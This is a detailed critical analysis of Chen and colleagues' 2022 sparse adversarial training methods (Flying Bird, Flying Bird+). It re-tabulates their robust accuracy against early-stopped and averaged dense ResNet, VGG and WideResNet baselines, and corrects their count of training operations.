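Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their three methods at 80% sparsity, and the order stays much the same. On CIFAR-10, Flying Bird has the highest peak robust accuracy (47.55%, against 47.06% for Flying Bird+ and 45.90% for Robust Bird), and Flying Bird+ has the highest robust accuracy at the final checkpoint (44.09%, against 43.57% for Flying Bird and 42.45% for Robust Bird).

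Flying Bird+ leads at the final checkpoint partly because its network is sparser by then. The version that starts at 80% sparsity ends with 40.42 billion operations per image, fewer than Flying Bird at 90% sparsity. Its peak accuracy is higher than that of the 90% Flying Bird (51.70% against 50.97%), but its final accuracy is lower (47.51% against 48.10%).

Greater sparsity generally lowers peak accuracy but also reduces the decline from that peak by the end of training. As Flying Bird's sparsity increases from 80% to 90% and then 95%, its peak falls from 51.62% to 50.97% and then 49.62%, while its final accuracy rises from 46.37% to 48.10% and then 48.46%. The decline therefore shrinks from 5.25 points to 2.87 and then 1.16.

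### Layer quotas and moving connections

At the final checkpoint, Flying Bird leads IGQ by 0.05 points. Chen and colleagues published one figure per method without a spread, and the random seed alone can cause differences of 0.3 points, so this is a tie. The tie matters because the two methods start from the same kind of mask and differ only in whether the connections move. Their finished networks need the same number of operations per image, which suggests that Flying Bird keeps the number of connections in each layer fixed throughout training.

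At 90% sparsity, random pruning needs 10% of the dense network's operations, as it would if every layer had the same sparsity. IGQ also picks connections at random but distributes them unevenly across layers, and it needs 18%. Comparing random pruning with IGQ therefore shows the effect of the layer quotas, and comparing IGQ with Flying Bird shows the effect of moving connections during training.

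| Change | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Layer quotas (random pruning to IGQ) | +2.65 | +3.08 |
| Moving connections (IGQ to Flying Bird) | +1.23 | +0.05 |

At the end of training, almost all of Flying Bird's advantage over random pruning comes from the per-layer quotas. This fits earlier work on ordinary training, in which Vysogorets and Kempe confirmed that when a method prunes a network before training, shuffling the surviving connections within each layer makes little difference as long as the network keeps 1% to 10% of its weights. A network at 90% sparsity is at the edge of that range. On this view, such pruning methods mainly find a good distribution of connections across layers.

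Flying Bird and IGQ finish tied, but moving the connections still has an effect. Flying Bird reaches a higher peak and then loses 2.87 points, while IGQ loses 1.69. Its robust generalization gap is also wider, at 20.07 points compared with 15.95. If Chen and colleagues measured the gap at the final checkpoint, Flying Bird withstood the attack on about 68% of its training images and IGQ on 64%. Moving the connections seems to let a sparse network fit more, as Liu and colleagues' account predicts, and in adversarial training that extra capacity increases robust overfitting.

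The other data sets and architecture support this reading. The next table gives final robust accuracy at 90% sparsity.

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pruning | 44.97 | 21.45 | 40.33 | 16.33 |
| SNIP | 47.85 | 24.46 | 44.27 | 20.30 |
| SynFlow | 48.02 | 24.62 | 45.79 | 18.88 |
| IGQ | 48.05 | 24.87 | 45.12 | 18.56 |
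| Robust Bird | 46.56 | 22.96 | 44.13 | 19.19 |
| Flying Bird | 48.10 | 23.57 | 45.55 | 18.86 |
| Flying Bird+ | 49.27 | 24.16 | 46.26 | 20.34 |

Flying Bird beats IGQ by less than half a point in three of the four columns and trails it by 1.30 points in the other. In all four, Flying Bird loses more robust accuracy after its peak than IGQ does. Flying Bird+ ranks first in three columns, though it leads SNIP by only 0.04 points on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100. In the fourth column, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, three static methods beat Flying Bird+.

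Changing the mask during training helps more clearly where a fixed mask struggles. At 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, Flying Bird finishes 0.9 points ahead of IGQ. On Tiny-ImageNet at 80%, it finishes at 19.00%, against 16.45% for Robust Bird, although Robust Bird is a weak stand-in for the better static methods. Evci and colleagues saw a far larger effect in ordinary training on ImageNet, where at 90% sparsity a moving mask reached 73.0% accuracy and a static one with the same layer quotas reached 67.7%. ImageNet has over a million training images in a thousand classes, so a network with a tenth of its weights has much less spare capacity there than on CIFAR-10.

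### Starting masks and update intervals

Chen and colleagues also varied the starting mask of Flying Bird+. The captions give a starting sparsity of 80%, but these runs probably started at 90%, because the IGQ row exactly matches the 90% result from the main comparison.

| Starting mask | Best | Final | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sparsity in every layer | 49.09 | 46.96 | 2.13 |
| ERK | 50.57 | 47.70 | 2.87 |
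| SNIP | 51.30 | 49.17 | 2.13 |
| GraSP | 50.76 | 47.88 | 2.88 |
| SynFlow | 50.56 | 48.75 | 1.81 |
| IGQ | 50.88 | 49.27 | 1.61 |

ERK (Erdős–Rényi-Kernel) is the rule that Evci and colleagues used to make large layers sparser than small ones. It sets the share of connections that a convolutional layer keeps in proportion to

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{in}}+n_{\mathrm{out}}+w+h}{n_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot n_{\mathrm{out}}\cdot w\cdot h}$$

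where n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output channels, and w and h the width and height of the filter. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 filters gets 134/36,864, or 0.0036. With 512 channels on each side, the figure is 1,030/2,359,296, or 0.0004, so the larger layer keeps about an eighth of the small one's share.

The starting mask changes the result by more than two points at each checkpoint. When Flying Bird+ starts with the same sparsity in every layer, it does worse than the static IGQ network, which reached 49.74% and 48.05%. Thirty-five rounds of rewiring did not make up for a poor distribution of sparsity across layers, though rewiring still helped, since the network finished two points ahead of random pruning. Chen and colleagues recommended SNIP as the starting point because of its peak result, while IGQ has a negligible lead at the final checkpoint.

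They tried six update intervals for Flying Bird+ as well.

| Steps between updates | Best | Final | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.32 | 49.02 | 1.30 |
| 500 | 50.57 | 48.37 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 50.99 | 48.34 | 2.65 |
| 2,000 | 51.19 | 48.39 | 2.80 |
| 5,000 | 50.39 | 48.49 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 50.08 | 48.02 | 2.06 |

They chose an interval of 2,000 steps because it gives the highest peak, but it also gives the largest decline. The shortest interval, 100 steps, finishes best, 0.63 points ahead of 2,000 steps, and loses less than half as much after its peak, so it would have been the better choice for reducing robust overfitting. This may be because new connections had too little time to grow, which would limit how much the network could fit.

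These differences are small, and the table has problems. The row for 2,000 steps, the method's standard interval, should match one of the main Flying Bird+ results, but it matches neither the 80% nor the 90% run. The row for 10,000 steps has the same best and final accuracy, to two decimals, as the static SynFlow network at 90% sparsity, which may be a copying error. The evidence for any particular interval is therefore weak, while the effect of the layer quotas is large enough to appear in every comparison that Chen and colleagues ran on the CIFAR data sets at 90% sparsity.

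## The 2022 results against early-stopped and averaged dense networks

Chen and colleagues measured most of their reported gains against a dense network trained for all 200 epochs. A dense network stopped at its peak is several points more robust and takes less computation to train. Comparing the same results with the dense network's best checkpoint changes the size of the gains and sometimes turns them into losses.

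### ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10

The dense ResNet-18 peaked at 51.10% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and finished at 43.61%. The table shows the differences between Flying Bird+ and this network in percentage points. "Final against final" compares both networks at the end of training, and "best against best" compares them both early-stopped. The last column compares Flying Bird+ at the end of training with the early-stopped dense network.

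| Starting sparsity | Sparse best | Sparse final | Final against final | Best against best | Sparse final against dense best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51.25 | 43.45 | −0.16 | +0.15 | −7.65 |
| 60% | 51.23 | 44.95 | +1.34 | +0.13 | −6.15 |
| 80% | 51.70 | 47.51 | +3.90 | +0.60 | −3.59 |
| 90% | 50.88 | 49.27 | +5.66 | −0.22 | −1.83 |
| 95% | 49.37 | 48.84 | +5.23 | −1.73 | −2.26 |

At 80% and 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ recovers between half and three-quarters of the robust accuracy that the dense network loses over the last hundred epochs. Its peak robust accuracy is close to the dense network's, 0.60 points higher at 80% sparsity and 0.22 points lower at 90%. At 95%, the sparse network has lost enough capacity that its peak is clearly lower.

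Sparsity reduces robust overfitting only when training removes well over half of the weights. The network at 40% sparsity lost 7.80 points after its peak, slightly more than the dense network's 7.49, and plain Flying Bird at 60% lost 7.62.

The last column is relevant to whether sparsity can replace early stopping. The 90% network came closest, finishing 1.83 points behind the dense network's best checkpoint. Across all the data sets and architectures that Chen and colleagues tested, no sparse network by any method finished within 1.7 points of the corresponding dense network's best checkpoint.

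It is hard to say whether the 0.60-point lead at 80% is real, because Chen and colleagues gave no error bars. The only hint about the spread is that their update-interval test doesn't match their main results for Flying Bird+. If the interval test repeated either the 80% or the 90% configuration, two runs of the same method differed by 0.3 to 0.5 points at the peak and by 0.88 at the end, which is about as large as the lead. The gains of four to six points at the final checkpoint are far too large to be noise of this kind.

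### Other data sets and VGG-16

The next table makes the same comparison for the other networks. Each Flying Bird+ cell gives the difference between the two best checkpoints, then the difference between the two final checkpoints.

| Network and data set | Dense best / final | 40% sparsity | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.93 / 19.62 | +0.42 / +0.86 | +0.02 / +1.76 | −0.27 / +3.75 | −0.67 / +4.54 |
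| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 20.84 / 15.76 | – | – | −0.48 / +3.35 | – |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 48.33 / 42.73 | +0.80 / +0.83 | +0.08 / +1.91 | −0.08 / +2.51 | +0.06 / +3.53 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 22.76 / 18.06 | +0.45 / −0.16 | +0.85 / −0.15 | +0.16 / +0.96 | +0.55 / +2.28 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 54.73 / 46.83 | – | – | +0.61 / −0.01 | −0.49 / +0.08 |

Together with the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, this makes 20 comparisons between best checkpoints. Flying Bird+ is ahead in 13 and behind in seven, with an average difference of +0.05 points. The 20 results are not independent, because the comparisons in each row share a single dense run. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, the sparse network leads at all four sparsities. This could be a small real gain, or the one dense run could have scored slightly low. Repeating the dense run a few times would have shown which explanation was right.

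The first row includes the example from the abstract, in which Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity cut robust overfitting on CIFAR-100 by 4.02 points. Of those points, 3.75 came from higher robust accuracy at the final checkpoint and 0.27 from slightly lower robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. Chen and colleagues described the network's accuracy as a comparable "boost", which is true of its standard accuracy and its final robust accuracy, but not of its best robust accuracy. An early-stopped dense network on this data set has 26.93% robust accuracy, while the sparse network has 23.37% at the end of training.

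On VGG-16, some sparse methods made robust overfitting worse. At 80% sparsity on CIFAR-10, Robust Bird's robust accuracy fell 6.03 points from its peak, compared with 5.60 for the dense network, and ended 1.07 points below the dense network's. On CIFAR-100 at the same sparsity, eight of the nine sparse methods fell further from their peaks than the dense network did and ended with lower robust accuracy.

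| VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, 80% sparsity | Best | Final | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 22.76 | 18.06 | 4.70 |
| Random pruning | 22.38 | 15.76 | 6.62 |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 22.98 | 16.32 | 6.66 |
| SNIP | 23.34 | 17.83 | 5.51 |
| GraSP | 23.05 | 16.50 | 6.55 |
| SynFlow | 23.02 | 17.67 | 5.35 |
| IGQ | 23.60 | 17.44 | 6.16 |
| Robust Bird | 23.46 | 17.48 | 5.98 |
| Flying Bird | 22.75 | 17.96 | 4.79 |
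| Flying Bird+ | 22.92 | 19.02 | 3.90 |

Seven of the nine peaked above the dense network, which partly explains the larger decline. Training to the end lost those gains, which early stopping would have kept. At 90% sparsity, however, most of the nine reduced the decline. The claim that both static and dynamic sparsity reduce robust overfitting holds for ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity and above, but on VGG-16 it depends on the method and the sparsity.

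### The WideResNet exception

Sparsity did not reduce robust overfitting in WRN-34-10, a Wide ResNet with about 46 million weights. It is the largest network in the 2022 experiments and the closest to the networks that top robustness rankings.

| WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 | Best | Final | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 54.73 | 46.83 | 7.90 |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 55.34 | 46.79 | 8.55 |
| Flying Bird+, 80% | 55.34 | 46.82 | 8.52 |
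| Flying Bird, 90% | 54.27 | 46.16 | 8.11 |
| Flying Bird+, 90% | 54.24 | 46.91 | 7.33 |

All five networks finished training with robust accuracy between 46.16% and 46.91%. At 80% sparsity, the decline from peak to final robust accuracy grew because the peak rose by 0.61 points while the final accuracy stayed about the same. Robust overfitting therefore got worse by the usual measure, but the early-stopped network got better, if the gain is more than noise. The two 80% networks have the same robust and standard accuracy to two decimals at the best checkpoint. They probably trained identically until Flying Bird+ began to adjust its sparsity, so the 0.61-point gain is one observation, not two.

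Chen and colleagues summarized these runs by saying that their methods significantly narrowed the robust generalization gap, by up to 13.14 points, and kept comparable accuracy. Both statements are correct, but the summary leaves out that the decline hardly changed.

The number of weights left in the network may explain the exception. WRN-34-10 at 90% sparsity still has about 4.6 million weights, roughly as many as ResNet-18 at 60% sparsity. At those sparsities, plain Flying Bird, which keeps its sparsity fixed, lost 8.11 points on WRN-34-10 and 7.62 on ResNet-18, both slightly more than the corresponding dense networks lost. ResNet-18 improved clearly only at 80% sparsity, with about 2.2 million weights, and at 90%, with about 1.1 million. If that pattern holds, WRN-34-10 might need 95% sparsity or more before its robust overfitting shrinks, but Chen and colleagues did not test it at that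 level. Two architectures are too few to establish a rule, but the result at 90% sparsity clearly did not carry over from the small network to the large one.

### Splitting the gap

The largest numbers in the 2022 results are for the robust generalization gap, which can narrow because test accuracy rises or only because training accuracy falls.

The split depends on the checkpoint at which Chen and colleagues measured the gap between training and test accuracy, which they did not state. For the dense WRN-34-10, it must have been the end of training. The gap was 52.60 points, and adding it to the best test accuracy of 54.73% would give an impossible training accuracy of 107.33%, while adding it to the final test accuracy of 46.83% gives 99.43%. The gaps for the other networks very likely come from the end of training too.

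For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the dense network ended with 82.43% robust accuracy on its training images, which is its final test accuracy of 43.61% plus the gap of 38.82 points. Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity ended with 64.43% (49.27 + 15.16). Its gap was 23.66 points smaller, of which 18.00 come from lower training accuracy and 5.66 from higher test accuracy.

| Flying Bird+ | Training accuracy, dense | Training accuracy, sparse | Gap narrowed by | From lower training accuracy | From higher test accuracy |
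|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 80% | 82.43 | 71.40 | 14.93 | 11.03 | 3.90 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 90% | 82.43 | 64.43 | 23.66 | 18.00 | 5.66 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 80% | 74.18 | 43.49 | 34.44 | 30.69 | 3.75 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, 80% | 52.60 | 32.35 | 23.60 | 20.25 | 3.35 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 80% | 70.73 | 62.99 | 10.25 | 7.74 | 2.51 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100, 80% | 81.24 | 53.65 | 28.55 | 27.59 | 0.96 |
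| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10, 80% | 99.43 | 93.55 | 5.87 | 5.88 | −0.01 |

Lower robust accuracy on the training set accounts for about three-quarters of the narrowing of the robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and for a larger share in every other setting. In the abstract's example, 30.69 of the 34.44 points come from the drop in robust training accuracy, from 74% for the dense network to 43% for the sparse one.

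A regularizer should make a network memorize fewer of its attacked training images, so a fall in training accuracy is expected, and in most of these runs final test accuracy rose with it. But how much the gap between training and test accuracy narrows is a poor guide to how much the network benefits. With Robust Bird on VGG-16 at 80% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the gap was 4.43 points narrower than the dense network's, but best and final test accuracy were both lower and the decline between them was larger. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 14.99 points narrower, but final test accuracy was 0.58 points lower.

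Early stopping narrows the gap too. In Rice and colleagues' 110-epoch ResNet-18 run, the gap was about 4 points at the best epoch and about 16 at the last. Chen and colleagues trained their dense ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and ended with a gap of 38.82 points. They did not report the gap at its best checkpoint, so we cannot tell from their results whether a sparse network has a narrower gap than an early-stopped dense one.

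### Stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with AutoAttack, on ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity.

| Network | CIFAR-10, best / final | CIFAR-100, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 47.41 / 41.59 | 23.16 / 17.68 |
| Robust Bird | 45.90 / 42.45 | 21.29 / 18.00 |
| Flying Bird | 47.55 / 43.57 | 22.74 / 19.44 |
| Flying Bird+ | 47.06 / 44.09 | 22.90 / 20.31 |

At its best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ beats the dense network by 0.60 points under PGD but trails it by 0.35 under AutoAttack. Also under AutoAttack, Flying Bird leads the dense network by 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 and trails it by 0.42 on CIFAR-100, while Robust Bird trails by 1.5 and 1.9 points on the two datasets. The AutoAttack results at the best checkpoint therefore give no sign that any of the three methods produces a more robust ResNet-18 than a dense network with early stopping.

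At the final checkpoint, Flying Bird+ still beats the dense network under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, but its lead is about a third smaller than under PGD. The lead is 2.50 points on CIFAR-10, against 3.90 under PGD, and 2.63 on CIFAR-100, against 3.75. The dense network overfits less under AutoAttack to begin with. There are no AutoAttack figures for 90% sparsity, VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet or WRN-34-10, so the largest final gain under PGD, 5.66 points, has no AutoAttack equivalent.

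They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, with 100 steps and only one round of its usual search over attack strength. This was a mild test, since the dense network's best checkpoint kept 75.76% accuracy, compared with 81.15% on clean images. Flying Bird+ again matched the dense network at the best checkpoint (76.00%) and beat it by 7.70 points at the final one (73.83% to 66.13%). That lead is three times as large as the one under AutoAttack.

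Another check was for masked gradients, which make a network look robust only because gradient-based attacks fail to find the perturbations that would fool it. Attackers can avoid this problem by preparing the perturbations on a separate network. If the sparse networks had masked gradients, these transferred attacks would have lowered their accuracy more than direct attacks did, but they barely lowered it. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoints scored 79.68% for the dense network and 79.47% for Flying Bird+ under transferred attacks, both within two points of their accuracy on clean images. The AutoAttack results support the same conclusion, because Square Attack, one of its components, uses no gradients. The robustness of the sparse networks seems to be real, and about equal to that of the dense network.

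### What the sparse networks do better

Matching a dense network with a tenth of the weights is useful but hard, as shown by the narrow dense networks that Chen and colleagues trained as a check, each with as many weights as a sparse one. On CIFAR-10, the one with as many weights as a 90% sparse ResNet-18 peaked at 46.81% accuracy under PGD. Flying Bird+ reached 50.88%, with better standard accuracy too (79.95% against 77.13%). It also led by 2.66 points at 80% sparsity and 3.38 at 95%, and on CIFAR-100 by 2.26 at 80% and 2.65 at 90%. For someone who needs a small robust network, this is the strongest result in the paper, and it holds at the best checkpoint, so early stopping doesn't explain it.

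Sparsity also has an advantage in standard accuracy, which is still rising when early stopping ends training. The next table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD, for ResNet-18, with Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity.

| Network and checkpoint | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, best | 81.15 / 51.10 | 52.03 / 26.93 | 43.57 / 20.84 |
| Dense, final | 83.38 / 43.61 | 53.91 / 19.62 | 46.64 / 15.76 |
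| Flying Bird+, best | 80.74 / 51.70 | 52.29 / 26.66 | 45.67 / 20.36 |
| Flying Bird+, final | 83.16 / 47.51 | 55.23 / 23.37 | 46.73 / 19.11 |

On all three data sets, the sparse network is more than three points more robust than a dense network trained to the end, and its standard accuracy is about the same or better. Sparsity is therefore an improvement for a team that is going to use the last checkpoint anyway.

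Compared with an early-stopped dense network, Flying Bird+ has higher standard accuracy but lower robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, its best checkpoint gains 2.1 points of standard accuracy and loses half a point of robust accuracy, while its final checkpoint gains 3.16 and loses 1.73. On CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, the final checkpoint has 82.65% standard accuracy and 49.27% robust accuracy, a gain of 1.50 points and a loss of 1.83.

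Sparsity mainly reduces the loss of robust accuracy in that trade. Training the dense network on CIFAR-10 past its peak adds 2.23 points of standard accuracy and removes 7.49 points of robust accuracy. For Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity, the same extra training adds 2.70 and removes 1.61. Someone who cares about clean images as much as attacked ones could reasonably prefer the sparse network's final checkpoint to either dense one.

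Sparsity does not clearly remove the need for a stopping rule. Early stopping needs validation images and a robust accuracy test during training, and Flying Bird+ needs both to adjust its sparsity. Flying Bird needs neither, but at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10 its final checkpoint was 3.00 points below the dense network's best. The sparse networks also gain from early stopping. In the first table above, the best checkpoint of Flying Bird+ beats its final one by 4.19 points at 80% sparsity and 1.61 at 90%.

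Sparsity does limit the harm from choosing a bad checkpoint. A dense network can lose seven points of robust accuracy this way, while a 90% sparse ResNet-18 loses at most about two. This would matter to someone who can't test robustness well during training, for example because the attack they care about is too slow to run every epoch. However, Rice and colleagues found that a thousand held-out images and an ordinary PGD attack are enough to pick a nearly optimal checkpoint, so few practitioners are in that position.

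### Adding weight averaging and distillation

None of the comparisons so far include weight averaging, which belongs in any well-tuned dense baseline. Chen and colleagues ran one experiment with it, adding the 2021 smoothing recipe (SWA and distillation) to Flying Bird+ and training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They wrote that Flying Bird+ brought extra robustness on top of these techniques, and concluded that the contributions were complementary. Based on this, they claimed "new state-of-the-art results" in the abstract.

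The experiment is much weaker evidence than the main tables. Its results appear only in a chart, and neither the text nor the appendix gives the numbers, the sparsity, the epoch at which averaging began or the weight on the teachers. The instructions Chen and colleagues published with their code include commands for the dense network, Robust Bird, Flying Bird and Flying Bird+, but not for the combination. "State of the art" can also only mean best among methods tried on this network, because Rebuffi and colleagues had already reached 60.07% under AutoAttack with a much larger dense network and no extra data.

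Chen and colleagues don't show that they tuned the dense networks as well as the sparse ones. They took the sparse methods' settings partly from a grid search and partly from the work of Liu and colleagues, but described no search for the dense network with SWA and distillation. Tuning the distillation settings alone gained Dong and colleagues about 2.5 points at the final checkpoint of their dense network. If the sparse network beat an untuned dense one by only a point or so, tuning could erase the difference.

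Averaging can also make a network less sparse if its mask changes during training. SWA averages each weight over many epochs, and Flying Bird+ may use a connection in one epoch and switch it off in the next. Suppose connection A has a weight of 0.20 until epoch 120, when connection B replaces it and grows to 0.20. An average over epochs 100 to 140 gives each a weight of roughly 0.10, so the averaged network uses both and is denser than any of the networks averaged. Flying Bird still replaces a quarter of its connections per update at epoch 100, and the share then falls towards zero. If averaging starts at epoch 100 and every replacement brings in a connection not used since then, the average could have about two and a half times as many connections as the network itself, or about half of all the weights at 80% sparsity. The real figure would be lower, because the updates often bring back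 connections they have just removed. Applying the last mask to the average, or freezing the mask before averaging begins, avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues did not say which they did, or whether the averaged network was still 80% or 90% sparse.

A direct comparison is missing, but figures from separate papers allow a rough comparison of the remedies, because the plain dense networks of Dong and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues score almost the same under AutoAttack.

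| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, plain PGD training (Dong and colleagues) | 47.35 | 41.42 |
| Dense, plain PGD training (Chen and colleagues) | 47.41 | 41.59 |
| Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity | 47.06 | 44.09 |
| Dense, self-distillation, tuned | 49.05 | 48.80 |
| Dense, two teachers and SWA, fixed settings | 49.98 | 49.89 |

Flying Bird+ gives no gain in robust accuracy over the dense network at the best checkpoint and a 2.5-point gain at the final one, while smoothing gives gains of 2.6 and 8.5 points. The smoothed dense network also has higher standard accuracy at its best checkpoint, 85.06% against 80.74% for Flying Bird+. However, smoothing requires training teacher networks, which sparse training does not.

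The dense recipe with SWA loses only 0.09 points after its peak, so there is almost no robust overfitting for sparsity to reduce. A sparse network could improve on it only by reaching a higher peak, and in the 20 comparisons above the average change in the peak was near zero. Chen and colleagues had claimed in 2021 that smoothing gives a better balance of standard accuracy and robustness than early stopping. A smoothed sparse network that matched a smoothed dense one with a fifth or a tenth of the weights would still be useful. Showing this would require figures for both networks at both checkpoints, several seeds, and a count of the weights that remain after averaging.

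## How much computation sparse adversarial training saves

According to Chen and colleagues, Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 84% fewer operations than the dense network. Their count overstates the saving in two ways, and a corrected estimate is about 58%. Stopping the dense network's training just after the first learning rate drop saves about 47%. These savings are in operations, not training time, because graphics processors (GPUs) rarely skip scattered zeros.

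### Rebuilding the total

The full dense run takes 297 million forward passes, at 33 per image in each epoch. Chen and colleagues list 260.07 billion operations for one pass through the dense ResNet-18, and multiplying the two figures gives their total of 772 × 10¹⁷ operations. Multiplying passes by operations per pass also reproduces the totals for Flying Bird.

The abstract reports computation savings of 87.83% in training and 87.82% in inference for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In the main results, these numbers match VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, while ResNet-18 saves 86.94%. One-shot magnitude pruning saves no training computation because it needs a full dense run first. At 80% sparsity, it takes 25% more computation to train than the dense network.

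The totals leave out the attacks on validation images. Running a ten-step attack on 5,000 such images after every epoch would add about 10%. Early stopping and Flying Bird+ both need these attacks, so leaving them out doesn't favour either method.

### Output channels counted twice

One pass through this ResNet-18 on a 32×32 image takes about 0.56 billion multiplications, or 1.1 billion operations if additions count separately. The listed figure is 234 times as large.

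A convolutional layer uses each of its weights once at every position in its output. An early layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 filters has 36,864 weights and an output of 32×32 positions, so it needs 37.7 million multiplications. The listed 260.07 billion comes out exactly if each layer's result is multiplied by its number of output channels again, the layers are added up, and the sum is doubled to include additions. That calculation counts the output channels twice, because the number of weights already includes them.

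This mistake distorts the percentages because it inflates wide layers more than narrow ones. A late layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 2.4 million weights but an output of only 4×4 positions, so it needs 37.7 million multiplications, the same as the early layer. Counting the channels twice makes it appear to need eight times as many. As a result, the last group of layers appears to account for 53% of the network's operations, when its real share is 24%.

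Flying Bird removes most of its weights from these late layers. Under the quotas of Vysogorets and Kempe, a layer with n weights keeps the share

$$d = \frac{1}{1+Fn}$$

where F is a constant chosen to reach the target sparsity. At 80% sparsity, the early layer above keeps 88% of its weights and the late one keeps 10%. Putting these shares into the double count gives 80.6 billion operations per image, which matches the listed figure for Flying Bird. At 90% sparsity, the results also agree (47.5 billion).

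Counting each channel once lowers Flying Bird's savings in operations, relative to the dense network, from 69% to 48% at 80% sparsity and from 82% to 64% at 90% sparsity. The savings of a network with the same sparsity in every layer don't change, because its share of the dense network's operations equals its share of the weights under either count.

### The shrinking network

Flying Bird+ removes more connections than it adds once the network starts to overfit, so its operations per image fall during training. But dividing its listed training operations by its listed inference operations gives 297 million passes, the same as for the dense network. Chen and colleagues must therefore have calculated the training total using one density for all 200 epochs.

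That is probably the density at the end of training. The network is listed as needing 40.42 billion operations for inference, about half of Flying Bird's 80.60 billion, although both networks are labeled "80%". If 40.42 billion were instead an average over training, the training total would be consistent, but the final network would need fewer operations for inference than listed.

Flying Bird+ probably begins its extra pruning only after the best checkpoint, which usually comes soon after the learning rate drops at epoch 100. At that checkpoint, its accuracy is identical to Flying Bird's both on WRN-34-10 at 80% sparsity and on CIFAR-100 at 60%.

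The method's settings are consistent with this timing. Suppose δ_p is 0.4 (the percent sign after it is doubtful) and the extra pruning applies at every update from epoch 100 onwards. The network would then keep 51% of its connections, close to the 50% to which the listed operations fall. If every layer shrinks in the same proportion, the network labelled 80% sparse ends at about 90% sparsity, and the one labelled 90% ends at about 95%.

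On that schedule, the network has on average about 81% of its starting connections over the run. Training would then take about 194 × 10¹⁷ operations instead of the listed 120 × 10¹⁷, which lowers the saving from 84% to 75%. If channels are also counted only once, the saving falls to 58%. The 58% depends on the assumed schedule, but the saving is at least the 48% of plain Flying Bird, because Flying Bird+ starts as the same network and then shrinks.

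### Stopping early and attacking once

The table gives each training run's computation as a percentage of the full dense run's on ResNet-18. The corrected column counts each output channel once and, for Flying Bird+, includes the gradual shrinking.

| Training run | Count of Chen and colleagues | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, ten attack steps, 200 epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Dense, ten attack steps, stopped after 105 epochs | 53 | 53 |
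| Dense, one attack step, 200 epochs | 18 | 18 |
| Same sparsity in every layer, 80% | 20 | 20 |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 31 | 52 |
| Flying Bird, 80%, stopped after 105 epochs | 16 | 27 |
| Flying Bird, 90% | 18 | 36 |
| Flying Bird+, starting at 80% | 16 | 42 |

Stopping dense training five epochs after the learning rate drop takes about as much computation as a full Flying Bird run at 80% sparsity, and it produces a more robust network than Flying Bird's final checkpoint. Dropping the learning rate earlier saves more computation. In the 110-epoch run from Rice and colleagues' code, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 64, so a dense run like it needs only about a third of the 200 epochs.

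Early stopping also works for sparse networks, and its savings multiply with those from sparsity. But Flying Bird+ would then lose most of its advantage over Flying Bird, because it does most of its shrinking after training would have stopped.

Sparsity still reduces the computation needed to run the trained network, while early stopping does not. If its layers shrink evenly, the final Flying Bird+ network needs about a quarter of the operations per image that a dense network needs, whether or not the dense network was stopped early.

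One-step training saves more computation than most of the sparse methods. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter popularized it in 2020 as fast adversarial training. It takes one attack step and one weight update per batch, so it needs 6 passes per image instead of 33, which is 82% fewer over the same number of epochs. It risks catastrophic overfitting to the single-step attack. Chen and colleagues wrote that their methods could be combined with one-step training for further savings, but they gave no results for the combination.

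All these comparisons assume that sparse and dense networks need the same number of epochs. According to *Balance is Essence*, sparsity makes the gradients noisier, which slows training. The paper's method counters this by mixing in gradients computed at an older copy of the weights. It reached the same accuracy as other sparse methods in up to 52.1% fewer epochs.

Training for fewer epochs does not always save computation, because the correction needs an extra gradient for every batch and a pass over the full data set once per epoch. In ordinary training, this roughly triples the computation per epoch, which would offset even the largest reported reduction in epochs. In adversarial training with ten attack steps, it raises the number of forward and backward passes per image only from 11 to 13, so the same reduction would still save a worthwhile amount of computation.

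### Why scattered zeros rarely save time

An operation count reflects the actual work only if the hardware skips every multiplication by zero. Most sparse training code instead stores the full weight matrix, multiplies it by a mask of zeros and ones, and runs ordinary dense multiplication on the result, so the processor does all the original work plus the masking.

Skipping the zeros means storing only the active weights and their positions. A common format keeps three numbers per weight (value, row and column), so a matrix at 90% sparsity takes 30% of the dense storage rather than 10%. The processor also has to fetch inputs from scattered places in memory. Dense multiplication reads long, regular blocks, which GPUs are built to process in parallel, so a GPU can often finish ten dense multiplications in less time than one with scattered inputs.

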